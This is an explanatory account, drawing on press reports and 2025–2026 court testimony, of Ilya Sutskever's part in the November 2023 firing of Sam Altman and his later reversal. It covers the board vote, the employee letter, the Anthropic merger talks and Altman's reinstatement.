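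She also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification after they fired him. This makes her more believable, because she was not describing his faults in order to get rid of him. But it is awkward for Sutskever that the person who knew most of the incidents at first hand did not agree that they called for "termination", at least by the time the board had acted. Sutskever testified that the two of them had long discussed Altman's removal, which suggests that she either changed her mind or had never gone as far as he thought.

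Murati had talked to the directors herself, so they did not have to rely on the memo to know what she thought. Toner testified that these conversations had been "a significant factor" in the decision, according to a Verge report copied on thevergetoday (2026). Toner also complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team this. Sutskever's account was second-hand, so hearing the same incidents from both him and Murati did not give the directors two independent witnesses.

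Some of the case against Altman came from elsewhere. Sutskever knew part of the Pachocki story himself, Toner had looked into the GPT-4 approvals, and McCauley knew whether she had said that Toner should go. According to Zvi's summary, Altman had also failed to tell the board that he personally owned OpenAI's investment fund, which he said was a temporary arrangement made for tax reasons. These examples and Murati's sworn account make it likely that Altman misled colleagues and directors several times. They do not make every claim in the memo reliable, and a few phone calls might have removed or strengthened the weakest ones. After Altman's return, a new board hired a law firm to investigate the firing.

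### Altman's answer to the charges

Altman answered before the jury on 12 May 2026, the day after Sutskever testified. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to Wang's live page, and he attributed some of the trouble to "misunderstandings". *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest. He also said he had not been aware of some of the specific accusations.

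That last point is fair, because Sutskever had deliberately kept the memo from Altman. Altman therefore had no chance in 2023 to explain what he had told Murati about the safety review or why Yoon was at their meetings.

By the time Altman testified, he had heard most of the charges, but his reported answers were general. "Misunderstandings" could explain the confusion over Kwon's legal advice. They explain less convincingly why Altman would have told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, if he did, because McCauley had not said so. His denial also covered only his intentions towards the board, whereas much of Sutskever's memo was about how Altman treated his executives.

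### How much of the case was about safety

Most of the known allegations concern management. Only the entry about the Deployment Safety Board in the table deals with a safety procedure, and even that is an allegation of lying. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, Sutskever wrote that Altman's behaviour was causing OpenAI to lose trust and productivity, a complaint that could apply to almost any badly run company.

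The people closest to the decision described it in similar terms. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", according to a Verge court report copied on techyes (2026). She had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her work. Toner told the jury that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Two years earlier, she had said that Altman withheld information from the directors for years, and denied that a technical advance had frightened them (Fortune, 2024).

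Zvi goes further and argues that the story of a revolt by "the safety people" was false and that Altman's allies spread it. He has said this consistently since 2023, and the documents released since then mostly support him. He is also sympathetic to people who worry about advanced AI, many of whom were hurt by the impression that they had tried to wreck OpenAI.

Only part of the 52-page memo is publicly known, so it may discuss safety more than its headings suggest. But Molo had every reason to look for such passages, because a written warning from the chief scientist that Altman was endangering the public would have strongly supported his argument that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The best-known safety example from the case is the review of GPT-4 Turbo, which Sutskever had no first-hand knowledge of.

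Superalignment is also missing from the known headings. If Sutskever had turned on Altman mainly because OpenAI was neglecting his team's work, one would expect a section about it. His reaction to Toner's article also suggests that this was not his main reason. She had criticised OpenAI and praised a rival known for its emphasis on safety, and he thought she had behaved badly.

Yet Sutskever saw Altman's honesty as a safety problem rather than an ordinary management problem. He made the remark in the New Yorker article about who should "have his finger on the button", and he meant that it should not be Altman. According to Reuters, he told the jury that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among those goals. He expected OpenAI to build a technology that could transform or destroy human life. The person in charge would have to report risks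 truthfully and accept being overruled, and Sutskever thought Altman did neither reliably.

Some of the directors agreed. Semafor, quoting the New Yorker, reports that they took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted in a job that put humanity's future in his hands. For them, a lie about a lawyer's opinion mattered even if the model was harmless, because he might later lie about a harmful one.

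Sutskever accused Altman of lying, and his concern about safety explains why he found the lying intolerable. The memo gives little sign that he would have tried to remove an honest chief executive for releasing products too fast. He also probably would not have taken the same risks to remove a dishonest one if the company's products had raised no serious safety concerns.

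## The vote of November 2023 and his defence of it

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). OpenAI's bylaws let directors act by written consent, so they did not need a meeting. Most accounts date the firing to Friday 17 November, when Altman and the public heard about it.

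### Thursday night to Friday afternoon

That night Sutskever texted Altman to ask whether they could talk at noon the next day. On Friday Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to go to the Formula 1 race, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of Karen Hao's book by the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. When he joined the video call, every director except Brockman was there. Sutskever told him that the board was firing him and that the news would go out very soon. Altman asked how he could help.

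At 12:19 p.m. Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call, and four minutes later he sent a link. On the call Brockman learned that Altman had been fired and that he himself was losing his board seat. He was also told that he was "vital to the company" and would keep his job as president.

These details come mostly from a post Brockman published that evening, which Axios reprinted in full in *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023). Brockman was angry and directly involved in the dispute, but he could check the times on his own phone and had no obvious reason to change them.

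| Who | When they learned of the firing (Pacific time) |
|---|---|
| Murati | Thursday night |
| Altman | Noon on Friday |
| Brockman | On a call set up at 12:23 p.m. |
| The public | At about the same time as Brockman |
| Other senior managers | Shortly afterwards, from the public announcement |

Brockman found out more than twenty minutes after Altman did, but people often get this order wrong. The technology blogger John Gruber, for example, wrote that Brockman found out five minutes before the board fired Altman (Gruber (2023)). Gruber was amazed that a board would fire a chief executive without first telling its own chairman, and the correction doesn't weaken that larger point.

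Brockman lost his board seat as well as the chairmanship. OpenAI announced that he was "stepping down as chairman", and he was not among the four remaining directors it listed. The board wanted him to stay at the company and report to the new chief executive, Murati. She had complained for some time that he went around her to Altman, which he could not have done once Altman was gone.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no time to object to the firing, though accounts differ on when it heard. Axios's source said it was one minute before the public, while another account says it was 10 to 15 minutes before Altman.

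### The fourth vote

The three independent directors held half the seats on the six-member board, so they needed a fourth vote to remove Altman. Altman would not have voted himself out, and Brockman, who resigned a few hours later, would almost certainly have sided with him. The fourth vote therefore had to come from Sutskever, who could have kept Altman in his job by abstaining.

Sutskever's vote counted the same as those of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, but it was the least predictable. He worked for Altman, had founded the company with him and Brockman, and owned shares in it. Weeks earlier, he had told Altman that he supported removing Toner. He was also the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI and could say from daily experience how Altman ran it.

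On Thursday, Sutskever could have stopped the firing alone, but his vote carried less weight once Altman was fired on Friday. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and three votes made a majority. The independent directors could now outvote him, and he needed at least two of them to agree before he could bring Altman back.

### Whether he led the firing

On the Monday after the firing, Fortune (2023) wrote that Sutskever had "spearheaded" it. Six months later, Fortune called Toner "one of the ringleaders" and said there were four "plotters". In the opening of an email published by Internal Tech Emails, Kevin Scott named Sutskever as the director who had been at odds with Altman and mentioned no other director.

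There is a good case that Sutskever led the firing. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, he sent Toner to Murati, and he wrote the memo. He also broke the news to Altman and arranged the call with Brockman. The directors may have chosen him to contact them because a request to talk from the chief scientist would look ordinary, while one from three outsiders might have alarmed Altman. But having him do it affected how people saw the firing. In Brockman's post, "Ilya" sends every message and announces the decision, and the other three directors are not named, so anyone who learned the story from that post would naturally conclude that Sutskever was in charge.

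The other directors also had their own reasons. Field reports Toner's testimony that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced those the board already had, including deceit, resistance to oversight and "manipulation" of the board's processes. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports her complaint that directors were routinely not told about major developments. Some of the concerns long predated Sutskever's approach to Toner. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's account, begins with what Altman told the board about safety approvals in winter 2022. Toner is defending her own decision, but Sutskever's testimony supports her on one point. The independent directors asked him for the written evidence, which they would have had less reason to do if they were merely following him.

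There is also little sign that he directed the board once he had made his case. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, when OpenAI's lawyer asked him to assess the process before the removal, he said it "was rushed" because "the board was inexperienced" in board matters. Although he was a member of that board, he talked about it somewhat as an outsider might.

His answer is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement, which said the firing followed "a deliberative review process". The directors had deliberated for weeks, but they were afraid that Altman would find out, and they did not take the time to check most of the memo or prepare the company's managers.

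Sutskever did not get a better job out of the firing either. The board's announcement listed him among the directors with the title he already had, chief scientist, and called Murati "the leader of the company's research, product, and safety functions", a description broad enough to cover his own work on research and safety. If he had organised the firing to regain control of research, the board would probably have given him some of that control. He may still have hoped that Murati, who shared his complaints, would treat him better than Altman had.

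Sutskever led the firing in the sense that he brought the case, pressed for dismissal and delivered the news. But the three independent directors had doubts before he made his case, and he did not control what the board did next.

### What he told the staff

Sutskever had to defend the decision at a meeting of OpenAI's employees later that Friday. According to The Information, when someone asked about the word "coup", he said that he could understand why people chose it but that he disagreed. He said the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which was to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity. The New York Times, citing a person briefed on the remarks, reported that he also rejected the phrase "hostile takeover" and said the firing was necessary to protect the mission.

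Sutskever was also asked whether "backroom removals" were a good way to govern the most important company in the world. He called the question fair and agreed that there was "a not ideal element to it", adding, "100%." He conceded that the board had handled the removal badly, but not that it had made the wrong decision. He made much the same distinction two years later, when he called the process rushed.

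Sutskever's defence was a reasonable account of the board's powers, since the directors answered to the nonprofit's mission and not to Altman, the staff or the investors. But employees also needed to know what Altman had done, and Sutskever gave no examples in his reported remarks.

In the Altman memo, Sutskever had told the directors that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". In public the board said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". A message to employees the next morning was milder still, citing "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

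The public statement was gentler than the memo and also made a different accusation. Most of the known parts of the memo concern how Altman treated Murati, Pachocki and other colleagues, while the statement did not mention executives. It said that Altman's lack of candour with the directors was "hindering" the board's ability to do its job, which is closer to Toner's complaints about ChatGPT and the safety approvals than to most of what Sutskever had written. The two accusations are compatible, since someone who misleads colleagues may well mislead directors too, but the official explanation reflected the independent directors' experience of Altman at least as much as Sutskever's.

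The board had understandable reasons to leave out the executives' stories. Most of them came from Murati, whom it had just put in charge, and she had been terrified that Altman would find out she was talking to the directors. Publishing an accusation of lying might also have led to a lawsuit. But without those stories, nobody outside the board could judge whether the firing was justified.

Sutskever's talk of the mission widened the gap. He thought Altman's dishonesty mattered because of what OpenAI was building, but there is no report that he explained this to the staff. He was OpenAI's best-known worrier about superintelligence, so when he said he had acted for humanity's benefit, many people assumed he thought Altman was being reckless with AI. On Monday, Fortune wrote that the two men had reportedly disagreed about safety and how quickly to release products. On the night of the firing,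 in posts that Gruber quoted, the journalist Kara Swisher had reported that her sources described a conflict between profit and caution, and also that the directors who voted against Altman felt he was manipulative. The memo is much closer to the second explanation.

### The reaction he expected

Hagey wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the staff's response "astounded" Sutskever because he "had expected the employees of OpenAI to cheer". When OpenAI's lawyer read him this sentence at the deposition, Sutskever said he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way", and when asked why, he answered, "That's what I thought."

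Sutskever's account is probably more reliable than Hagey's. He was describing his own expectation under oath, and it is unflattering, because it means he thought hundreds of people would be indifferent when their chief executive was removed without explanation. Hagey never interviewed him, so her sentence must rest on what other people believed he thought. However, he was recalling this almost two years later, when he had reason to play down any earlier confidence.

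If Sutskever had expected the staff to cheer, he must have believed that most of them shared his view of Altman and would be grateful to the board. Expecting indifference suggests that he saw Altman as a manager the company could replace fairly easily. That would be a natural mistake for a scientist who thought OpenAI's success came from its research, and it might explain why he came to the staff meeting with so little to say about Altman's conduct.

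The secrecy of the plan also made it hard for Sutskever to find out how employees saw Altman. Apart from the independent directors, he discussed it mainly with Murati, and he could learn little about ordinary employees' views from her complaints. Those employees saw Altman mostly as the company's successful public face. Sutskever could not ask around without alerting Altman. The other directors made a similar mistake. TIME reported in December 2023 that they had expected pressure from investors and the media but had misjudged the reaction inside the company. They had thought the executives were on their side because some had complained to the board about Altman.

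Employees also had money at stake, whatever they thought of Altman. The firing put at risk a planned share sale that, according to The Information, would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

### The first resignations

Brockman was the first to leave, writing to employees a few hours after the announcement, "Based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023). So the board's attempt to keep its "vital" president had failed by Friday evening.

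Three senior researchers resigned after him that night. SiliconANGLE (2023), citing The Information, identified them as Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor, who had been at OpenAI for seven years. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* says that dozens of other employees had also resigned by the end of Friday, but the reports from that night name only these three, and the paper's count may include people who left over the weekend.

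Pachocki's resignation was the most damaging, because OpenAI was relying on him for its next main model. He also knew Sutskever far better than most employees did. But Altman had just promoted Pachocki, which gave him a personal reason to be loyal. His departure is therefore better evidence of whom he wanted to work for than of whether he thought the accusations were true.

Madry's decision to resign is more surprising, because his job was to look for dangers in advanced AI and he might have been expected to sympathise with a chief scientist who said he was protecting OpenAI's mission. His resignation shows that the firing did not simply divide people who worried about AI from people who wanted to sell it, though one case cannot establish what safety researchers in general thought.

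Four departures were few in a company of about 770 people, and most researchers had not yet had time to decide what to do. But the departures suggest that Sutskever's scientific reputation gave him less authority over his colleagues than he may have assumed. Researchers could admire his work and still not accept, on his word alone, that Altman had to go. He may not have realised this at once, because he probably missed much of what employees were posting in support of Altman. Reuters reports that he told the court he avoided the internet for most of the weekend after the vote.

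## His reversal between 17 and 21 November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told OpenAI's staff that the board was doing its duty. By Monday morning, he had publicly expressed regret for his part in the board's actions and signed a letter threatening to leave unless every director, himself included, resigned. He later testified that he was afraid the company would be destroyed. Other events that weekend could also have changed his mind, including a proposed merger that he hated and, reportedly, a tearful appeal from Greg Brockman's wife.

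### The executives' warning and Toner's reply

The four directors had voted Altman out one by one on a 15-minute video call on Thursday afternoon, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. OpenAI's executives began trying to reverse the decision within hours of its announcement. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever describes a meeting at which they told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this was inconsistent with OpenAI's mission. He does not date the meeting, but The New York Times reported that week that it was a video call on Friday, hours after the firing.

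Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled that she put it "even more directly than that". The nonprofit existed to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and the company was only a means to that end, so a director could reasonably argue that losing OpenAI was better than leaving someone dishonest in charge of AGI. But the directors had told the executives very little about what Altman had done, so the executives could not judge whether it was bad enough to justify losing the company.

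OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever whether he had agreed with Toner. He said he could imagine agreeing in "hypothetical extreme circumstances", but that at that point it was "definitely 'No' for me". He did not remember how he had reacted in the meeting. If he remembers his view correctly, he and Toner had both voted to fire Altman but disagreed about how much they were willing to lose to keep him out. His answer also suggests that he did not see Altman's leadership as an immediate danger to humanity, since such a danger would have given him good reason to agree with her.

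According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes at one meeting to explain the firing or resign, or the executive team would quit. The directors did not resign that weekend, and Murati and her colleagues stayed to negotiate.

Sutskever heard the executives' warning himself on Friday, but he missed much of the evidence that it was true. Field describes hundreds of employees posting hearts in support of Altman, along with the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Sutskever avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know about the staff revolt at first, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. He had expected employees not to feel strongly about the firing, so he may have thought the executives were exaggerating. That would explain why their warning did not change his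 mind until the end of the weekend.

### The merger talks with Anthropic

On Saturday or Sunday the directors discussed a proposal for OpenAI's rival Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take charge of it. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a board call. He then joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, and remembered Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least one other person on the line. He said they were excited about the idea but raised practical problems, and the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began.

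Sutskever did not know what the problems were. Marketing AI Institute suggests they probably involved both companies' complicated agreements with investors, which is plausible but a guess. Press reports from November 2023 said Dario Amodei had turned the board down. Sutskever's account is consistent with those reports if Amodei liked the idea at first and then decided it could not work.

Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the proposal. When Eddy asked why, he answered, "I just didn't want to." At the trial he put it more mildly, saying he was "not excited" about a merger, Reuters reported.

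Sutskever's history with Amodei offers a possible explanation for his reversal, though he did not give it himself. Amodei had once wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever thought Altman should have refused him outright. A merger on these terms would have given Amodei even more than he had asked for. Weeks before the firing, Sutskever had also thought it nearly improper for Toner to praise Anthropic in print. He had voted to replace Altman with Murati, a colleague he trusted, and two days later his fellow directors were talking to a competitor about taking over the company.

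The directors disagree about how seriously the board considered a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that the other three directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was and that Toner seemed the most supportive, though he could not definitely remember anyone arguing for it. After the deposition became public, Toner wrote that she "wasn't the one who made" the call with Anthropic happen, and that Sutskever was wrong to think the other directors had supported a merger.

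Toner's first point conflicts with Sutskever's testimony less than it seems to. He had said he did not know whether she contacted Anthropic or Anthropic contacted her. Marketing AI Institute's summary goes further than he did by saying he identified her as the person who suggested the merger. Her second point does contradict his testimony, and no public record of the call settles the disagreement. Toner had reason to play the episode down, because it makes the directors look careless with the company they controlled. Sutskever, who strongly opposed the idea, may have mistaken his colleagues' willingness to listen for support. They had just lost their chief executive, their president and three senior researchers, and could have wanted to hear any offer without wanting to accept it.

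Eddy's questions also had a purpose, since portraying the directors who fired Altman as close to a rival helped OpenAI's case. She had earlier asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, the foundation's link to Holden Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever confirmed the marriage but had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection to the foundation.

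### Emmett Shear and Microsoft's offer

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate their return. Between that evening and Monday morning, Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages, which became a trial exhibit. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", presumably a new set of directors. He and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it would not work and they needed to start preparing "plan b".

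Altman, still hoping for good news, asked Murati for a hint of how things were going. She replied, "Directionally very bad." She wrote that the directors had gone through their reasons with her and wanted a new chief executive, neither Altman nor herself, in place that night. She called their choice a "rando twitch guy", referring to Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the live-streaming site Twitch. Altman was confused because the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

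Field places part of this exchange at around 2:30 on Monday morning. That is hard to reconcile with Shear's appointment on Sunday 19 November, so the times on the exhibit may come from another time zone. The order of events is clearer. The board chose Shear before Sutskever signed the employee letter.

The board also issued a statement on Sunday defending the firing as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". It said Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined the board's ability to supervise the company. Murati told Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning that statement. It is unclear whether Sutskever approved the statement.

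How he voted on Shear is not publicly known either. The four-member board needed three votes to appoint a chief executive, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have done it without him. But The Information reported that night that Sutskever told employees that Altman would not return and that Shear would take over. He may have voted for Shear, or the board may have sent him only because he was the one director who worked at OpenAI. In the messages that Field quotes, Murati describes the board as united and mentions no dissenter. So on Sunday night Sutskever either still supported the board or had kept his doubts from the staff and from Murati.

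Dozens of employees responded to Shear's appointment by announcing that they would resign. Nadella then said that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, where Pachocki and the two other researchers who had resigned on Friday would join them. Microsoft also assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them.

Nadella testified that he had worried about employees leaving en masse. He wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

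His offer made a mass resignation much more likely. Employees who quit on Friday would have given up their jobs and perhaps the value of their shares with no clear alternative. By Monday they could share the risk by threatening to leave together, and they could expect to keep working with the same people.

It also weakened Toner's argument about the mission. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that Microsoft already had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, the right to place 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI, and the computers that ran the models. If the staff had moved there, they could have continued much of the same research under Altman, without a nonprofit board that could fire him. Asked in court what would have happened if OpenAI had imploded, Nadella said, "It all just doesn't disappear."

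A director who feared Altman's control of AGI therefore had a good reason to want OpenAI to survive, even with Altman running it. No public evidence shows that Sutskever reasoned this way, and he testified that he did not know about Microsoft's plans at first. Still, he could have supported Altman's return without deciding that Altman was trustworthy.

### The statement of regret and the employee letter

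Early on Monday 20 November, Murati texted Microsoft's Kevin Scott that she and her colleagues were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked, "For real this time?" She answered, "It seems so. Ilya signed our petition."

Sutskever also posted a short public statement, which Hetzner and Ivanova reported that morning in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). It began, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI, that he loved "everything we've built together" and that he would do "everything I can to reunite the company".

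His statement of regret was narrow. He regretted taking part in the board's actions, which could mean the firing, the way the directors carried it out, the removal of Brockman as chairman, or all of these. He did not mention Altman by name, apologise to him, or say that the accusations were false. When he wrote that he had not meant to harm OpenAI, he was referring to the consequences of the firing, not the reasons for it.

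Sutskever could have regretted firing Altman in a way that might destroy the company while still believing that Altman had lied. His later testimony is consistent with that reading, because in 2025 he confirmed that the charge on the first page of the Altman memo had been his view when he wrote it. Many readers understandably took the statement as an admission that Altman had done nothing wrong, since people usually expect someone who regrets an accusation to say whether they still believe it.

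The employee letter was much harsher. Its signers told the directors that their conduct had made it clear they did not have "the competence to oversee OpenAI". They accused the board of negotiating in bad faith, being willing to destroy the company and providing no evidence for its allegations against Altman. They also objected to the board replacing Murati as interim chief executive after two days. They wrote that they would move to Microsoft "imminently" unless all the current directors resigned, and they wanted Altman and Brockman back.

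Sutskever was one of the directors the letter condemned, so by signing it he was threatening to quit unless he himself resigned from the board. The employees were right that the board had shown them no evidence, but Sutskever had set out evidence in a 52-page memo for the directors that autumn, and Murati, the first person to sign the letter, had supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots.

Sutskever may have signed the letter without agreeing with every line. People often sign a joint letter because they support its main demand, and he had no chance to negotiate the wording if he wanted to join quickly. According to Fortune, he told the court that he signed it to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He could want the letter to succeed for that reason without thinking its criticisms were fair.

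The number of signers grew quickly. Hetzner and Ivanova counted more than 500 of 700 employees on Monday morning, including Sutskever. The usual later figure is 745 of about 770, or roughly 97%, and Field gives more than 750. The differences probably reflect when people counted, though estimates of staff size also varied.

Hemmadi (2026) wrote in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* that Sutskever supported Altman's return after Microsoft had offered to hire everyone and most of the staff had threatened to quit. This is broadly right, but Sutskever signed the letter while it was still collecting names. He was responding to a revolt he could see growing, and he joined it before he knew that almost everyone would.

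### The explanations for his change of mind

#### Fear that OpenAI would collapse

At the trial, Sutskever said of his support for Altman's return, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." He attributed his reversal to the instability that followed the firing, according to Piedmont Exedra. Both Piedmont Exedra and the Observer report that he called asking for Altman's return "a Hail Mary", an American football term for a long, desperate pass late in a game.

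Evidence from the time supports this explanation well. His statement on Monday was about harm to OpenAI and reuniting it, so he did not invent the concern for the court. The threat was also real by then, because senior researchers had resigned, most of the staff were preparing to follow, and OpenAI's largest investor had jobs ready for them.

The executives told Sutskever on Friday that OpenAI would be "destroyed", and in 2026 he used the same word to describe what he had feared. They may have eventually persuaded him, or he may have adopted their description in hindsight. Either way, he had moved from the position of a board that could consider losing the company to the executives' position that losing it was unacceptable.

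Wanting to save the company is a more flattering explanation than giving in to pressure, and it was easier for him to say in court than that he had feared losing his friends or his money. But he seems to have cared a great deal about OpenAI. "I felt like I put my life into it," he testified, according to WIRED, "and I didn't want it to be destroyed."

#### The Anthropic merger

Sutskever opposed the merger more strongly than anything else the board is known to have discussed that weekend. He had wanted to replace Altman, but the directors he had helped to put in control were willing at least to discuss letting a rival run the company. This may have made him doubt their judgement.

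But the merger talks had failed by Monday, so Sutskever did not need to bring Altman back to prevent a merger then. At most, he could have feared a similar proposal later. In the released testimony, he did not connect the merger with his change of mind. The proposal probably made it easier for him to break with the other directors, but there is no direct evidence that it caused him to do so.

#### The loss of the researchers

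Sutskever knew better than the independent directors how few people could lead the training of OpenAI's next main model. One of those people was Pachocki, who had resigned on the first night. Sutskever had complained to the board about how Altman promoted Pachocki, but OpenAI could not easily replace Pachocki's knowledge or that of the researchers who might follow him to Microsoft.

Murati had the same fear. On Monday morning she asked Nadella to publicly support the OpenAI team, because it was important that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk. Losing the researchers would also have hurt Superalignment, which needed OpenAI's most advanced models and had trouble getting chips even while the company was intact.

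This reason is hard to separate from the fear of collapse. OpenAI rented much of its computing power from Microsoft, so its staff were a large part of what it had. When Sutskever said the company would be destroyed, he may have meant mainly that its researchers would leave.

#### Personal appeals

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2023 that Sutskever changed his position after intense discussions with employees and a conversation with Greg Brockman's wife, Anna. She reportedly cried and pleaded with him at OpenAI's offices, where he had officiated at the couple's wedding four years earlier.

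The story came from unnamed sources, and the released pages of his deposition do not cover it. If accurate, it helps explain the timing of his reversal. Sutskever had been avoiding the internet, and people who spoke to him in person could make him see how badly the firing had hurt his colleagues and tell him things he had missed, such as how many employees were ready to leave.

Anna Brockman's appeal is less convincing as a complete explanation. Sutskever had written a critical memo about Brockman as well as the one about Altman, and had gone ahead with the firing despite their long friendship. He also took a public position, signed the letter and later voted for Altman's return, which went further than expressing sympathy in private. The appeal could have moved him to reconsider, but the threat to OpenAI gave him a reason to act.

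#### His shares

Sutskever's large stake in OpenAI would have lost much of its value if the company had collapsed. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Sutskever whether he had been concerned, on the Saturday after the firing, about losing his equity. Sutskever said, "I was not concerned."

Sutskever's lawyer would not let him put a value on his shares, but she offered to let him say whether he had thought they would lose value. Molo insisted on the number, so Sutskever never said in the released pages whether he had expected a loss. Even if he was confident of keeping his shares, he could still have feared that they would soon be worth very little.

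His answer also applied to Saturday, when he may not have known about the staff revolt or Microsoft's plans. It is weaker evidence about Sunday night, when the danger to the company was much more obvious. Molo also began to ask whether Sutskever had been concerned about losing his equity, but withdrew the question.

None of this shows that money changed his mind. He owned the same shares when he voted to fire Altman, and trying to save OpenAI would have protected their value whether or not he cared about it, so his actions are consistent with either motive. His denial deserves some weight because he gave it under oath, but it does not rule out a financial motive.

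The best-supported explanation is that Sutskever feared OpenAI would collapse, including by losing its researchers. This also explains why he could change his mind about Altman's return without withdrawing what he had said about Altman's honesty. The personal appeals may have made the danger feel real to him, and the merger talks probably weakened his loyalty to the other directors. His shares may also have mattered, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

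### What his reversal could and could not do

After the firing, Sutskever was one of four remaining board members and could not bring Altman back alone. His reversal only changed how many of the independent directors had to agree.

| Decision | If Sutskever opposed Altman's return | If Sutskever supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing Altman back | All three independent directors had to agree | Two of the three had to agree |
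| Blocking his return | One independent director was enough | Two had to refuse |
| Appointing someone else | The three could do it together without him | The three could do it together without him |

Sutskever's reversal made it somewhat easier for Altman's supporters to bring him back, because one determined director could no longer block his return. But it had no immediate effect while D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were united. They could have removed Sutskever, since the bylaws let a majority remove any director, though there is no report that they tried. Bringing Altman back would have required the votes of two of those three directors whether Sutskever stayed and supported it or resigned.

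His change mattered more outside the boardroom. He had brought the case against Altman, written most of it down and defended the firing in front of the staff. After he signed the letter, the remaining three directors had to defend the decision without him. Murati, their other main source inside the company, had also signed the letter. Employees and investors who did not know about the memo could easily conclude that the board no longer had a case.

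His signature also made it safer for researchers who respected him to join the revolt, though it is impossible to say how many did so because of him. The revolt would almost certainly have been very large without him, because Murati's name was already at the top of the letter, Microsoft had offered jobs, and the letter was gathering hundreds of names within hours.

His defection was a sign to Microsoft and OpenAI's other investors that the board might give way. Murati's message to Scott shows that she saw it the same way. Thrive Capital, the investment firm due to lead OpenAI's planned share sale, was reportedly also pressing for Altman's return. But Murati was too optimistic about how quickly the directors would yield. She had texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi". They held out for another day and a half after Sutskever changed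 sides.

That delay makes his claim about saving OpenAI hard to take literally. He may have believed that the company would be destroyed unless he acted, but the other directors could still have refused to reinstate Altman. They could also have given in without him, under pressure from Microsoft and nearly all the staff. His reversal made a settlement more likely and probably faster, but it was not enough to produce one on its own, which fits his description of it as a Hail Mary.

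Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI and Altman agreed in principle that he would return as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair a new initial board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events that led to his firing. Sutskever voted to reinstate Altman, Reuters reported, and at least two of the independent directors must have agreed for the board to approve it. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever then left the board, leaving D'Angelo as the only remaining director of the four who had fired Altman.

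## What he did and said afterwards, 2023 to 2026

Sutskever lost his board seat when Altman returned, but he stayed on as chief scientist for six more months. He then left to start his own company and said very little about the firing until lawyers questioned him under oath.

### His last six months at OpenAI

On returning, Altman wrote to staff that he loved and respected Sutskever and had "zero ill will" towards him, according to Futurism's *Et Tu, Ilya?*. He added that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at OpenAI. They evidently found no lasting arrangement, as Sutskever stayed away from the office and Jan Leike ran Superalignment without him.

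On 14 May 2024, OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would succeed him as chief scientist. Altman called each of them "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation" and described Sutskever as "a dear friend". In his farewell, Sutskever praised Altman, Brockman, Murati and Pachocki.

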